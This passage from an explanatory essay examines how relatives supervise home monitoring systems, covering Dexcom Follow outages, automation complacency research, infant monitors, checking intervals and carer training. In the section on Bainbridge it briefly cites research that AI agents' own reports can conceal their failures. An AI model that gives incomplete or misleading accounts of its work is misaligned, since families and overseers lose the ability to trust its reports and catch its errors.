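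Alerts to a relative's phone also depend on the manufacturer's servers and a notification service, and they can fail while readings still get through. IsDown's *Outage in Dexcom* (2023) reproduces a notice about Dexcom Follow, the app that shows a child's glucose readings on a parent's phone. For about 15 hours, the app displayed current readings when opened, but its notifications arrived two hours or more late. A parent who opened the app at bedtime to check that it was working would have seen a current reading and gone to sleep reassured.

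The last place an alert can fail is the phone. In February 2025 the American regulator of medical devices warned people with diabetes and their carers about this problem (FDA, 2025). An app may lack permission to send notifications, or a do-not-disturb or focus mode may block them. Wireless earphones or a car's audio system can change the volume of alerts or prevent them from arriving. The app may not support an update to the phone's operating system. The phone may also put an app into "deep sleep" after a period without use, which is a problem for a relative, who has little reason to open an app that seldom alerts her.

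The people who reported missed alerts thought they had set their phones up properly. The FDA says in its press release that, in some cases, a missed alert may have contributed to severe low or high blood glucose, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin) or death. The agency doesn't give the number of cases or separate alerts missed on a patient's own phone from those missed on a relative's.

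The FDA advises users to check their alert settings at least once a month and after every system update or new accessory. It also tells them to turn off automatic updates until the manufacturer confirms that the app works with the new version. This is sound advice for keeping alerts working, but it delays security fixes. It also makes a parent responsible for testing software that two companies keep changing.

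### The Dexcom outage of November 2019

Dexcom Follow, the service that passes glucose monitor readings and alerts to parents, spouses and other carers, stopped working on the night of Friday 29 November 2019, during the Thanksgiving weekend. O'Connor (2019) reported in the *New York Times* that the outage began at around midnight. According to MedTech Dive, a child wearing a monitor could still use it, but the service no longer passed the readings and alerts to carers.

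Early on Saturday, a ten-year-old boy in Connecticut had a dangerous drop in glucose while he slept, and his mother's phone gave no alert. At about five o'clock his six-year-old brother heard him moaning and screamed for help. Their parents managed to rouse him and brought his glucose back up with apple juice and sweets.

*Parents of Children With Diabetes Are Furious Following the Blackout* (Mukherjee, 2019) quotes another parent, who woke at six to find that the app had been down since one. Follow is supposed to show a "no data" notification when readings stop, but this parent had not received one. Dexcom posted one of its first notices on Facebook at 8:03 on Saturday morning, Pacific time, roughly eight to eleven hours after the service stopped, depending on the time zone of O'Connor's midnight. A parent who did not follow the company on Facebook could have waited longer to find out.

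Some parents noticed the fault but mistook its cause. In ASweetLife's *The Dexcom Follow App Crash, and the Ensuing Outrage*, a mother staying at a hotel describes waking at about three to find a reading on her daughter's phone and a blank display on her own. Until seven that evening she thought the problem was at their end, so she kept checking the hotel wifi and asking her daughter to restart her phone, which usually solved such problems. Her assumption was reasonable, since most gaps in a family's data have a local cause.

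Dexcom announced on Monday night that performance was "near normal" (MedTech Dive, 2019), but it did not fully fix the service until midweek. Dexcom's chief executive, Kevin Sayer, apologised in a video two weeks after the outage. Crotti (2019) reports in *Dexcom CEO apologizes for remote monitoring outage* that Sayer blamed badly configured components the company had added while moving to a new cloud platform. Sayer called the delay in telling customers "unacceptable" and promised in-app messages and a web page showing the service's status.

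Before services like Follow, a parent who wanted to know a sleeping child's glucose had to go to the child. The accounts suggest that many parents who used Follow no longer got up at night to check, though nobody surveyed parents about what they had stopped doing. Weston Nordgren, the father of a child with diabetes, told MedTech Dive that Follow was meant as a "side dish" but that many families had come to treat it as the main course. Families whose child was diagnosed after the service began may never have had another routine to go back to.

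The reported harm was small compared with the alarm. By 2 December, Mukherjee had found no reports of devastating health effects, and the boy in Connecticut recovered at home. Nobody was systematically counting cases, though, so this does not show that no child was hurt. Thousands of people were cut off overnight, and parents may well have treated other lows without reporting them. The boy's case became known because his brother woke up and his mother spoke to a reporter.

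### Later outages

Dexcom now has the public status page that Sayer promised. Pingoru's *Dexcom Outage History* (2026), which copies its notices, lists seven disruptions mainly affecting Follow between January 2025 and March 2026. Each lasted between 20 minutes and almost two and a half hours, for a total of about nine hours. The notices for two longer faults with user registration also list Follow among the affected services. The record runs to early November 2026 and shows no Follow disruption after March.

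Nine hours in more than a year is a good record for most software, but a parent cannot choose when those hours fall. Dexcom cannot prevent every fault, because it depends on services run by other companies. Dexcom's *Cloudflare, GCP IAM outage* (2025) attributes a disruption of over two hours in June 2025 to two of them, Cloudflare and Google.

The outage of 5 December 2025 suggests that parents were still not being reliably told when data stopped arriving. In the petition *Improve Dexcom Follow Safety*, Brooks (2025) describes finding out by chance, at nearly two in the morning in California, that no data had arrived for more than 90 minutes. There had again been no "no data" alarm, and Dexcom's website showed everything as working. Other parents were using baby monitors or sleeping on their children's floors. The status record lists the incident as starting at 1:26 am in California, about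 an hour after Brooks's data stopped, so its durations may understate how long families were without the service. Brooks's petition is one parent's account, and it conflicts with the record on what the status page showed by two o'clock.

Even planned changes can end a relative's alerts. Dexcom told customers in New Zealand that it would discontinue the old Follow app on 31 January 2026 and that existing users could keep it only until April. A grandparent who had installed the app years earlier and rarely looked at it would have had to learn of the change and switch in time.

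### Unreported faults in Minnesota

A failure can also go unreported for months. In the Minnesota trial, Gaugler and colleagues gave families of people with dementia a system of motion sensors that sent alerts by phone or email. A technology specialist set it up and was available to repair it. About a year into the study, staff discovered that families often had not told the specialist when the system malfunctioned.

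The researchers then added a monthly phone call to every family with the system. Afterward, families reported a lack of alerts and other problems more often. Gaugler and colleagues also attributed this to families using the system more, so the rise does not measure how many faults had gone unreported. Still, asking families directly seems to have brought out problems that an open offer of help had not.

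The carers' comments suggest why. One wrote after 18 months that her family had "never gotten an alert" and could perhaps do with a refresher course. She did not know whether the system was broken, they had set it up wrongly, or nothing had happened that called for an alert. An 88-year-old carer said that the system did not react when she spent six days in hospital after a heart attack. That may have been a fault, or the system may not have been set to detect her absence. Another carer, like the mother in the hotel, assumed that the difficulty was hers, and stopped asking for help because she felt she should have been able to work it out herself.

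One carer tested the system herself by logging in at night to watch the record of movements. She trusted it while she slept only after the record proved accurate. Her test showed that the sensors were sending data, but not that an alert would wake her.

### Ways to detect a silent failure

The basic remedy is to make the equipment send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, so that a missing signal reveals a fault. TSA describes alarm units that contact a management platform every few seconds or minutes, but warns that this heartbeat proves only that the unit can reach the platform. It may still be unable to reach the monitoring centre.

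TSA therefore recommends a separate test call to the centre every day. Analogue alarms made one every 28 days, so a fault could go unnoticed for four weeks, compared with about one day now. The daily call carries only data, so TSA also wants the service to test the voice connection with the user each month. None of these tests covers the link from the centre to the daughter, so they would not reveal that she has changed her number.

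A test alarm checks more of the alert's route when the supervised person triggers it. Hillingdon Council's *Technology Enabled Care (TEC)* describes a base unit that plays a spoken request to test the pendant if it has gone unused for 60 days, and repeats the request until the owner presses the pendant. Pressing it checks the pendant, the base unit and the connection to the centre. But the owner has to understand the request, and a father with dementia may not. The centre also receives the test as an ordinary alarm, so an operator has to find out that nothing is wrong.

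For a relative who gets alerts directly, the closest equivalent is an alert on lost data. This alert should not depend on the servers whose failure it is meant to reveal. Such dependence may be why the "no data" notifications did not appear in 2019. A safer design would put a timer on the parent's phone that restarts with every reading and sounds an alarm if it runs out. The alarm would not need an incoming message, although a muted phone or an app in "deep sleep" could still prevent it from sounding.

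Such an alert can itself cause false alarms, because data often stops for harmless reasons. A child leaves the phone upstairs, its battery runs out or a new sensor is still warming up. Suppose this causes three gaps a week long enough to trigger the alert, while the service itself fails once every two months, about as often as Follow did in 2025. The parent would get roughly 26 alerts about harmless gaps for each one about an outage. Strictly, most of those 26 would be nuisance alarms rather than false alarms, because data really has stopped.

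Waiting longer before sounding the alert would remove many of these. With a one-hour delay, the phone would ignore most short gaps, but in a real outage the parent would not know for an hour that monitoring had stopped. A notice from Dexcom would help parents tell the two cases apart, because the company can see when thousands of families lose data at once. Brooks asks for such notices by email and push notification. One would also have spared the mother in the hotel a day of restarting phones.

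A second channel can keep alerts coming when the first one fails. TSA considers an alarm unit with both a mobile and a broadband connection less risky than one with a single SIM card, and recommends testing both routes where possible, since an untested backup can also fail silently. Some families use Dexcom Follow together with Nightscout, an open-source program that also sends glucose readings to relatives. According to MedTech Dive, the foundation behind Nightscout offered $500 during the 2019 outage for an independent app that would report whether Follow was working. But two channels protect only against faults they do not share. If both apps take readings from the same sensor and send alerts to the same silenced phone, the parent will hear neither. Using both apps may also mean getting two alarms for every low when both are working.

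All these measures need someone to be responsible for noticing a missing signal and acting on it. In telecare, TSA gives this responsibility to the service provider, which should receive a list of alarms that have missed their test call at least daily and follow them up, without putting them ahead of emergency calls. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Digital telecare commissioning guidelines* (2026), which are meant to help public bodies buy such services, set requirements for resilience and access to performance data. A family that buys its own equipment may have no provider with this duty. Under Dexcom's user agreement, as MedTech Dive described it in 2019, customers were to rely on the monitor itself when the data service was down, and the company disclaimed responsibility for outages outside its direct control, so parents had to notice the failure themselves, often at times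 when they were asleep.

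## Complacency when the system usually works

Complacency develops over a long period in which nothing seems to go wrong. Better equipment can therefore increase complacency even as it eliminates alarm fatigue, which develops after many alarms that were not worth answering.

Suppose a daughter replaces her father's fall detector, which gives one false alarm a week, with one that gives one a month. She will have less reason to resent the alerts. But each false alarm also made her ring her father and accidentally tested the sensor, the connection and her phone. The number of these tests will fall from about 52 a year to 12.

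### How reliability reduces checking

The daughter has limited attention, and most of her tasks go wrong quickly if she neglects them, but the monitoring app rarely does. Each time she spends a few minutes checking it and finds everything normal, she waits a little longer before the next check. When the sensor eventually fails, she will probably not notice.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on this effect in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. A relative supervising a parent's flat nearly always has other tasks competing for their attention.

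The review links complacency to automation bias, which means accepting a system's output despite contrary evidence that one has or could get. This can cause an error of omission, as when the father sounds confused on the phone but the daughter does not visit because the app shows a normal day. It can also cause an error of commission, as when she approves a payment that an AI agent recommends although she remembers paying the same bill last week. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A leaflet telling the daughter to stay alert will probably achieve little, and asking her brother to look at the same app may not help much either.

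The classic demonstration of complacency is an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. In a simplified flight simulation, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. The system handled a constant share of faults for some participants, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants with the constant system detected about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose system varied. Participants noticed the failures easily when monitoring the engine gauges was their only task.

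A sensor that behaves the same way every day for a year is more like the constant system. The laboratory detection rates do not apply to homes, because even the better system missed one fault in eight, which few families would tolerate. Rarer failures are probably harder to notice, but the experiment did not test failures as rare as those of a good home sensor.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

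A decade earlier, in *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) had explained why this problem is so hard to solve through design, writing mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is working properly. The person also gets whatever tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate.

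According to vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. This suggests that relatives' strong motive to care does not extend their attention by much. Cook and colleagues interviewed a mother who had heard of another parent who sat and watched the video monitor of a child with epilepsy. That parent was far from complacent, but Bainbridge considers it humanly impossible to keep up that kind of watching.

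An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Bainbridge argues that if the equipment has worked acceptably for a long time, the operator will not notice. Managers traditionally made operators write down readings at intervals to keep their attention, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. An app that asks the daughter to tap "seen" every morning would probably have the same weakness.

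Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the father's boiler is slowly failing, a smart thermostat runs it for longer and longer to keep the flat at 20°C, so the daughter's app shows a steady 20 until the boiler can no longer cope, perhaps on the coldest night of the year. Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems should fail obviously. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the same body of ideas to AI agents and cites research showing that an agent's reports can conceal its failures. A household that judges an agent by the agent's own weekly summary could miss the errors it most needs to find.

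Bainbridge was thinking of trained operators who worked in shifts and could call a supervisor. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of her paper, repeats the point that people who supervise automation need to be skilled at monitoring it. Most relatives lack this skill, so her argument should apply more strongly to them.

### Drivers who supervise their cars

The best long-term evidence on ordinary people comes from partially automated cars. The car steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Like relatives, these drivers supervise a system that nearly always works, without professional training.

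For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. Cameras recorded how often the drivers used a phone or the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or did something else that occupied their hands and eyes. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into group A, who drove before the updates, group B, who drove between them, and group C, who drove after both. The table shows the share of motorway driving time that each group spent distracted.

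| Group | Weeks 1–2, driving by hand | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving by hand | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first more careful with the automation than without it. Within a month, their distraction with Pilot Assist had more than tripled. This fits the idea that people watch an unfamiliar system closely and relax as it proves reliable. From the start, Group C was distracted about a third of the time.

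These figures are uncertain. Group B's 24.7% rests on a total of about 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist by ten people, and group A's increase fell just short of statistical significance. Besides using different software, group C did much more motorway driving, and its introductory session emphasised the system's benefits, whereas groups A and B heard more about its limits. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the study's published abstract, suggests that a lot of driving in conditions where the system performs well may bring on distraction sooner. That would fit the mechanism above, but the sales-like introduction may also have contributed.

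An earlier analysis of group A suggests that having part of the task to do helps drivers stay engaged. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) found that drivers handled their phones or let go of the wheel more as they got used to Pilot Assist. With cruise control alone, which leaves the steering to the driver, they were no more disengaged than when they drove by hand.

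Not every study finds a worrying change. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, filmed people on their commute for six to eight weeks and told them to leave the automation off one day a week. Listening to the radio was the only secondary activity that increased on the other days. Drivers also chose to steer for themselves when conditions were demanding. However, the cars' warnings became more frequent over time, which Cooper and colleagues read as a sign that drivers had grown more relaxed. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), summarising what appears to be the same project, reports that attention to the road under automation fell significantly after six weeks, at least on easier roads.

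The newest evidence is closer to the Boston study's. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) combined four sets of recordings from everyday driving. Drivers did secondary tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when the automation was on than when it was available but off. But drivers tend to switch it on when the road is easy, and they might have picked up their phones then anyway. The control days in the commuting study deal with this problem better.

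Many drivers probably watch less as they come to trust the car, but how much less is uncertain and may depend on the car. The AAA Foundation's project page *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) notes that most earlier research used the first versions of partial automation systems, and that manufacturers have since improved driver monitoring.

Applying these driving and laboratory results to homes requires inference. A driver can see the road and would be in any crash, whereas a daughter monitoring her father through an app is somewhere else, and he bears the physical risk. If people relax in a car, they may well relax more at a distance. But nobody expects the daughter to watch continuously, so her complacency would take the form of longer gaps between checks, which the driving studies did not measure. It is also an inference that families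 would look at the hob less often after fitting an automatic stove shut-off, stop trying the door after fitting a smart lock, or stop checking a camera after the first week.

### Infant monitors and false reassurance

Consumer infant monitors offer more direct evidence from homes. A baby wears a sock or vest that tracks breathing, heart rate or blood oxygen, and a parent's phone sounds an alarm if a reading looks dangerous. Many parents who buy these monitors fear sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of a baby under one year old.

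*Home Cardiorespiratory Monitoring in Infants at Risk for Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* (Sodini, Paglialonga and colleagues, 2022) reports that home monitors do not effectively prevent SIDS. They may help some babies who have had a frightening episode of another kind, provided the family has learned what the monitor can and cannot do.

A parent could hardly discover from experience whether a monitor prevents SIDS. The American SIDS rate in 2019 was 33.3 per 100,000 births, or about one baby in 3,000 (Sodini et al.). If a monitor did nothing to prevent SIDS, about 2,999 of every 3,000 homes using it would still have no SIDS death. Most of those parents could truthfully say that they had used it every night and their baby was fine.

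Some monitors also miss the events they are supposed to detect. Carroll, writing for *Physician's Weekly*, describes a test of two products by the paediatrician Chris Bonafide. The Owlet Smart Sock 2 sometimes missed low blood oxygen and often gave false alarms, while the Baby Vida missed unhealthy readings completely. The Owlet's false alarms would at least have given its owners frequent reason to doubt it, whereas a silent Baby Vida would have seemed the better product.

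*The Accuracy of a Commercial Wearable Neonatal Home‐Monitoring Device* (Noone, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a vest called the Goldilocks Suit on a mannequin. The researchers pumped air into the mannequin for 30 seconds, stopped, and timed the alarm on the phone, 30 times at each of five pressures. At the best pressure, the suit detected 94% of the pauses in breathing. At the lowest, which moved the chest only slightly, as quiet breathing does, it correctly detected 3% of events. Alarms appeared 30 to 82 seconds after the air stopped. The listed affiliations include the manufacturer, which makes the poor results easier to believe. Results from a mannequin may not hold for a baby, but a parent who glances at a green icon would not know that the alarm can take more than a minute to appear.

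Noone and colleagues also cite research with links to manufacturers in which up to 84% of parents said they slept better with a monitor and 96% felt less anxious. Even if their relief was real, it was not necessarily justified, and a reassured parent may give up some other precaution. Rachel Moon, who chairs the SIDS task force of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said in HealthDay's *Are high tech baby monitors worth it or even safe* that her main concern was parents becoming complacent.

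Some anecdotes support her. *Why tech infant monitors don’t really protect your baby from SIDS* (2023), a *Boston Globe* article, quotes a parent who finds sharing a bed with her baby nerve-racking but feels better about it when he wears his monitor. Another parent posted on Reddit that monitors can create a false sense of security, but that they still liked the extra reassurance when co-sleeping. Some manuals warn against using the devices this way.

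Relying on a monitor instead of safe sleeping could do more harm than the monitor's own errors, because safe sleeping is the measure with evidence behind it. Sodini and colleagues report that sleeping face down raises the risk of SIDS between 1.7 and 12.9 times. They also report that the American SIDS rate fell by about three-quarters between 1990 and 2019, which they attribute to preventive measures such as safer sleeping. But a few quotations and a specialist's concern cannot show how many parents take more risks because of a monitor. Some parents may have already been sharing a bed with their baby and bought a monitor because this worried them. A convincing study would give monitors to some families at random and compare how safely babies slept in the two groups.

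### When less checking is rational

A relative is complacent only if she checks the system less often than she should. If failures are rare and each check takes time, daily checks may be a waste, and a good supervisor would save her effort for something else.

Suppose a check takes c minutes, and the father's detector fails silently q times a day on average. When it works, it catches rs falls a day, in the notation used earlier for false alarms. L is the cost of one fall that goes undetected because the detector has failed, also in minutes. If the daughter checks every T days, a failure lasts about T/2 days before she finds it. As long as failures are rare, her total cost is roughly:

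cost per day = c/T + q × rs × L × T/2

The first part is the time she spends on checks, and the second is the expected harm from failures she has not yet found. The total is lowest when T = √(2c / (q × rs × L)).

In the running example, rs is 0.009 falls a day. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, the detector fails once in two years, and the daughter would give up 100 hours (6,000 minutes) to prevent one undetected fall. She should then check about every 16 days. Her checking time and the risk to her father, converted to minutes at that rate, together come to 1.2 minutes a day. The total would be about ten minutes a day if she checked daily, and more than three if she checked once a quarter, nearly all of it risk. So by her own standards, it is sensible to check about twice a month, but not to go months without checking.

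Measuring the harm of a fall in time is crude, and 100 hours may be far too low. At 1,000 hours, the best interval between checks drops to five days. The daughter also does the checks while her father suffers most of the harm from failures, so an interval that suits her may not be one he would choose.

A deeper problem is that she does not know q. If the detector fails every four months, she should check it about once a week, but if it fails once in ten years, every five weeks is enough. Even if she noticed every failure, a year without one would rule out little beyond the most frequent of these rates. But she finds silent failures only by checking. If she checks less, she finds fewer of them, so the detector seems more reliable and she has an apparently good reason to check even less. Her father could end up with a dead sensor even if her reasoning was sound at every step.

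The formula also assumes that failures and falls happen independently. A winter power cut might stop the broadband, heating and lights together, making the father more likely to fall while the detector is down. If a fall is ten times as likely during that time, the best interval between checks shrinks from 16 days to five. Even that may not help, since a power cut can begin and end between two checks. It would be better to check after a change, such as a storm, a phone update or a new router. Failures can also affect many households at once, as in the Dexcom outage, so a neighbour who uses the same service may be no backup.

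### Remedies and their evidence

The most obvious remedy is to prompt people to pay attention, as carmakers already do. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the American road safety institute IIHS, describes 14 first-time users of Tesla's Autopilot who drove about 12,000 miles with it over a month. If the car did not detect a hand on the steering wheel, it showed a reminder, then sounded louder warnings and finally locked the driver out of the system.

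Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before a reminder escalated, but they also looked away and did other things more often in the seconds around each reminder. A relative who has to confirm every day that all is well could similarly learn to answer the prompt without checking.

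Someone can plant failures to test whether the relative notices them. With the father's agreement, for instance, the daughter's brother could disconnect the kitchen sensor for a day to see whether she realises, while someone else keeps an eye on the flat. In a 2008 laboratory study of a simulated process plant, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had met failures of an automated adviser during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely, so experiencing failures seems to improve checking in a way that a warning does not.

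This approach has limits. Bainbridge warns that if designers deliberately make a system fail more often, the operator will stop trusting it. She cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A test at home should therefore not make the equipment itself less reliable, and the brother should tell the daughter about it soon afterwards. The test should not be a fake fall, which would be a deliberate false alarm. With one test every two months and one real failure every two years, 12 out of 13 failures would be tests, so the daughter would also have to avoid assuming that a dead sensor is one of her brother's tests.

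Another remedy is to show the relative how confident the system is, or where it has recently gone wrong. According to slides published by NASA, the more a system automates, the worse the problems when it fails, and transparency can reduce these problems by helping people understand the situation. Bainbridge objects that nobody watches a display they expect to show nothing wrong. In a home, the information would have to reach the daughter without her looking for it, perhaps as a weekly message that the kitchen sensor lost contact twice and last detected movement at ten past nine. This would give her some idea of the failure rate needed for the calculation. But it would also add to the messages she receives, and if it is the same every week, she will probably stop reading it.

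Periodic manual operation is the best supported of these remedies, although the support comes from outside the home. Bainbridge suggests that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift. The abstract of *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which presents a computer model of complacency, treats intermittently returning control to the operator as an established way to prevent it.

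Sharing control all the time may help too. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners of partly automated cars. Some of the cars keep the automation on when the driver steers a little, and others switch it off. Owners of cars that keep it on were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would keep driving hands-free when the traffic or road would worry most people. These are stated intentions, and more cautious people may have bought those cars, but the result agrees with the finding on cruise control.

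Manual operation at home can be a small task. The daughter could ring her father every Sunday before she opens the app, ask what he has done that day, and check his answer against the record of movements. In a household with an AI agent, she could work out one bill a month herself before looking at what the agent proposes to pay. Doing the task first gives her evidence from outside the system, which people with automation bias fail to use. It also keeps her in practice in case the system stops. The Sunday call takes little extra effort if she would have rung anyway, but checking a glucose sensor is more of a burden for a parent who has to prick a sleeping child's finger.

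## What untrained relatives do not know, and what training changes

The daughter stays in practice by ringing her father before she opens the app, but only at things she already knows how to do. She may read an alert from the kitchen sensor the moment it arrives and still respond badly. To respond well, she needs to know what is normal for her father, what the alert means, how the sensor works and how it can fail, and what to do next. The table gives examples for the kitchen sensor and for an AI agent that pays his bills.

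| Knowledge | Kitchen sensor | AI agent that pays bills |
|---|---|---|
| What normal looks like | He naps after lunch and eats next door on Thursdays | His gas bill is usually about £90 |
| What the alert means | "No movement" refers to one room, not the whole flat | "Payment scheduled" means that the money has not left yet |
| How the device works and fails | A flat battery can look the same as no movement | The agent may take the amount from an old email |
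| What to do next | Ring him, then the neighbour who has a key | Cancel the payment and check for others like it |

Relatives tend to know what is normal for the person, having learned it over years together, but somebody usually has to teach them the rest, such as how the equipment works. Operators at a monitoring centre know the equipment but not the person. *Lifestyles in Later Life* (Hamblin, 2014) describes a case that needed both kinds of knowledge. A deaf woman of 77 set off her fall detector while hoovering and did not hear the operator's call, so her daughter went to check. The centre could tell the daughter that the alarm had come from the fall detector, not the pendant. The daughter knew that her mother rarely wore the detector, so a real emergency was unlikely. If the alarm had gone straight to her phone without naming the device, she would have had much more reason to worry.

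### What families are taught

Most relatives get little training, even for tasks that can do obvious harm. In a briefing on *Caregiving in the US 2025*, its survey with AARP, the National Alliance for Caregiving (2025) reports that 55% of American carers perform medical or nursing tasks, such as injections and wound care, while 22% have had training for them. If the 22% is a share of all carers, at most two in five of those who do these tasks have been trained, but if it is a share of those who do them, only about one in five have. According to AARP, only 11% of the 6,858 carers surveyed had training for everyday help such as washing and dressing. There seems to be no national figure for training in alarms, sensors or apps.

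Hamblin's paper comes from AKTIVE, a British project that followed frail older people with telecare in Leeds and Oxfordshire, along with their relatives and the people who assess, install, monitor and respond. The researchers looked for where the service could fail, and traced many problems to people whose part in it had ended long before an alarm sounded. A poorly trained installer might not check that the person can work the equipment, or might not teach the family. An assessor might choose a device that the person cannot operate, and the resulting failure later looks like the user's mistake.

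Some interviewees did not know basic things about their equipment. A 71-year-old man had been "terrified" about getting his pendant wet until the interviewer told him it was probably waterproof. He could easily have taken it off in the shower, where people often fall. A man whose wife had memory problems said so much time had gone into discussing the setup that the demonstration of how to use the equipment was very quick. He wanted somebody to come back and explain it.

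Relatives also learned about faults as they occurred. One man kept leaving his tablet dispenser on its side after taking his tablets. It beeped, he phoned his family, and they came over to find nothing else wrong. A brief explanation from the installer would presumably have spared them some of those trips.

Even relatives' knowledge of what is normal has gaps, especially at night. A 96-year-old woman's bed sensor was going off far more often than her family realised. They heard about an alarm only when the response team went out, and she could not remember the others to tell them. They may have been confident but wrong about how she slept.

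AKTIVE could not measure how common these problems were, and its equipment is now more than a decade old. But *What makes AI useful for older adults?* (Green, 2026) reports AARP's finding that some home technology for older people still falls short because of complicated setup and unclear instructions.

### Predicting what a device will do

A relative who cannot predict how a device should behave will struggle to notice when it goes wrong. Researchers can test how well people predict home automation by showing them a rule and asking what will happen.

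Suppose the daughter sets her father's heating to turn on if the temperature falls below 18°C while he is at home. She expects the flat to be warm whenever he is in. But the system may act only at the moment the temperature drops below 18°C. If that happens while he is at the shops, he will come home to a flat at 15°C and the heating will stay off.

In *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (2015), Huang and Cakmak studied this confusion between events, which happen at one moment, and states, which last. People interpreted such rules inconsistently and made errors when they wrote rules to produce a given result. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury and colleagues, 2019) tested people on rules that somebody else had written, which is closer to a relative's position. The 153 online participants saw a series of if-then rules, half of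 which contained a bug. For most of the ten types of bug, they were worse at predicting what a rule would do when the bug was present.

This is discouraging because supervisors most need to predict correctly what a faulty rule will do. The participants could also read the whole rule, whereas the daughter may never see the rule behind her kitchen message. With an AI agent, there may be no fixed rule to read, so she would have to judge the agent by its actions. Spotting an error in an action trace, the agent's record of its steps, is a separate skill.

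### Learning one device with a nurse's help

Relatives can learn an unfamiliar device quickly if somebody teaches them and remains available. *Informal Caregivers’ Experiences with Performing Telemonitoring in Heart Failure Care at Home* (Aamodt, Lie and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with nine relatives in Norway and Lithuania. Each had helped someone with severe heart failure take a daily measurement for 30 days after the patient left hospital, using a device that detects signs of fluid building up in the lungs. The relatives attached three cables to the patient's chest and three to the back, took three readings and texted them to a nurse.

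The training took one hour in the patient's home on the day after discharge. The nurse used teach-back, in which the learners carry out the task themselves while the teacher watches. The teacher can then see whether they have understood, which she couldn't tell by asking "Is that clear?"

The first days were still difficult. Poor contact between the patches and the skin set off alarms, and some relatives feared their readings were wrong. The nurse helped by phone, suggesting more gel or a more upright position, and sometimes visited. Measuring then became routine, and one wife said it took less than ten minutes. Relatives also found their own ways to place the patches correctly. For example, they photographed the patient's back or marked the skin with a waterproof pen.

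One wife told her husband's doctor that his readings had got worse while his weight and breathlessness increased, and the hospital readmitted him. She used all four kinds of knowledge: she could see that he was worse than usual, knew what the readings meant, could take them properly and knew whom to tell.

The nine relatives had agreed to take part, so they are not typical. Two of the paper's authors had trained the families, who may have been kind in their answers as a result. The relatives never had to interpret the readings alone, because the nurse received them too. The month of support probably mattered at least as much as the first hour.

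### Home dialysis and home ventilation

Home dialysis and ventilation are better evidence that relatives can become competent, because families do what hospital staff used to do, and mistakes can be fatal. In peritoneal dialysis, fluid passes in and out of the abdomen through a permanent tube to remove waste that failing kidneys leave in the blood. Each connection to the tube must be clean, because bacteria can cause peritonitis, a dangerous abdominal infection.

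International guidelines recommend five days of peritoneal dialysis training, at about three hours a day, according to Gursu, Shehaj and colleagues (2023) in *The optimization of peritoneal dialysis training in long-term*. A Chinese centre described in the International Council of Nurses' *Intensive training programme reduces the incidence of peritonitis in peritoneal dialysis patients* provides four eight-hour days of training, with six or seven practice procedures a day. Staff check daily what trainees have learned. The course ends with a theoretical and a practical exam, and anyone who fails gets another day of training.

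Home haemodialysis, which cleans the blood in a machine outside the body, takes much longer to learn. Most of the programmes in *Programmatic variation in home hemodialysis in Canada* teach one patient at a time, for four to seven hours a day, three to five days a week. *Understanding Home Hemodialysis Patient Attrition* reports a median training time of six weeks, which would be 72 to 210 hours at that pace. All the Canadian programmes send a nurse or technologist to the first treatment at home. Of the 167 patients in the attrition study, 20 never started treatment at home, mostly by choice or for medical reasons.

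Most of these trainees are patients, but some programmes include relatives. The *Renal Association Clinical Practice Guideline on Haemodialysis* suggests that patients, care partners or both should reach a defined set of competencies. The *Position Statement of the Brazilian Society of Nephrology on Home Hemodialysis* sets a training minimum of two months or 24 sessions for patients, and calls for someone at home to learn to recognise alarms and act on them.

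Relatives can do this work well. In a French study that Gursu and colleagues cite, patients who had private nurses handle their dialysis had a higher risk of peritonitis than those whose family helped them. The nurses may have had frailer patients, so this does not prove that relatives are better, but it suggests that people without a professional qualification can learn precise, repetitive work.

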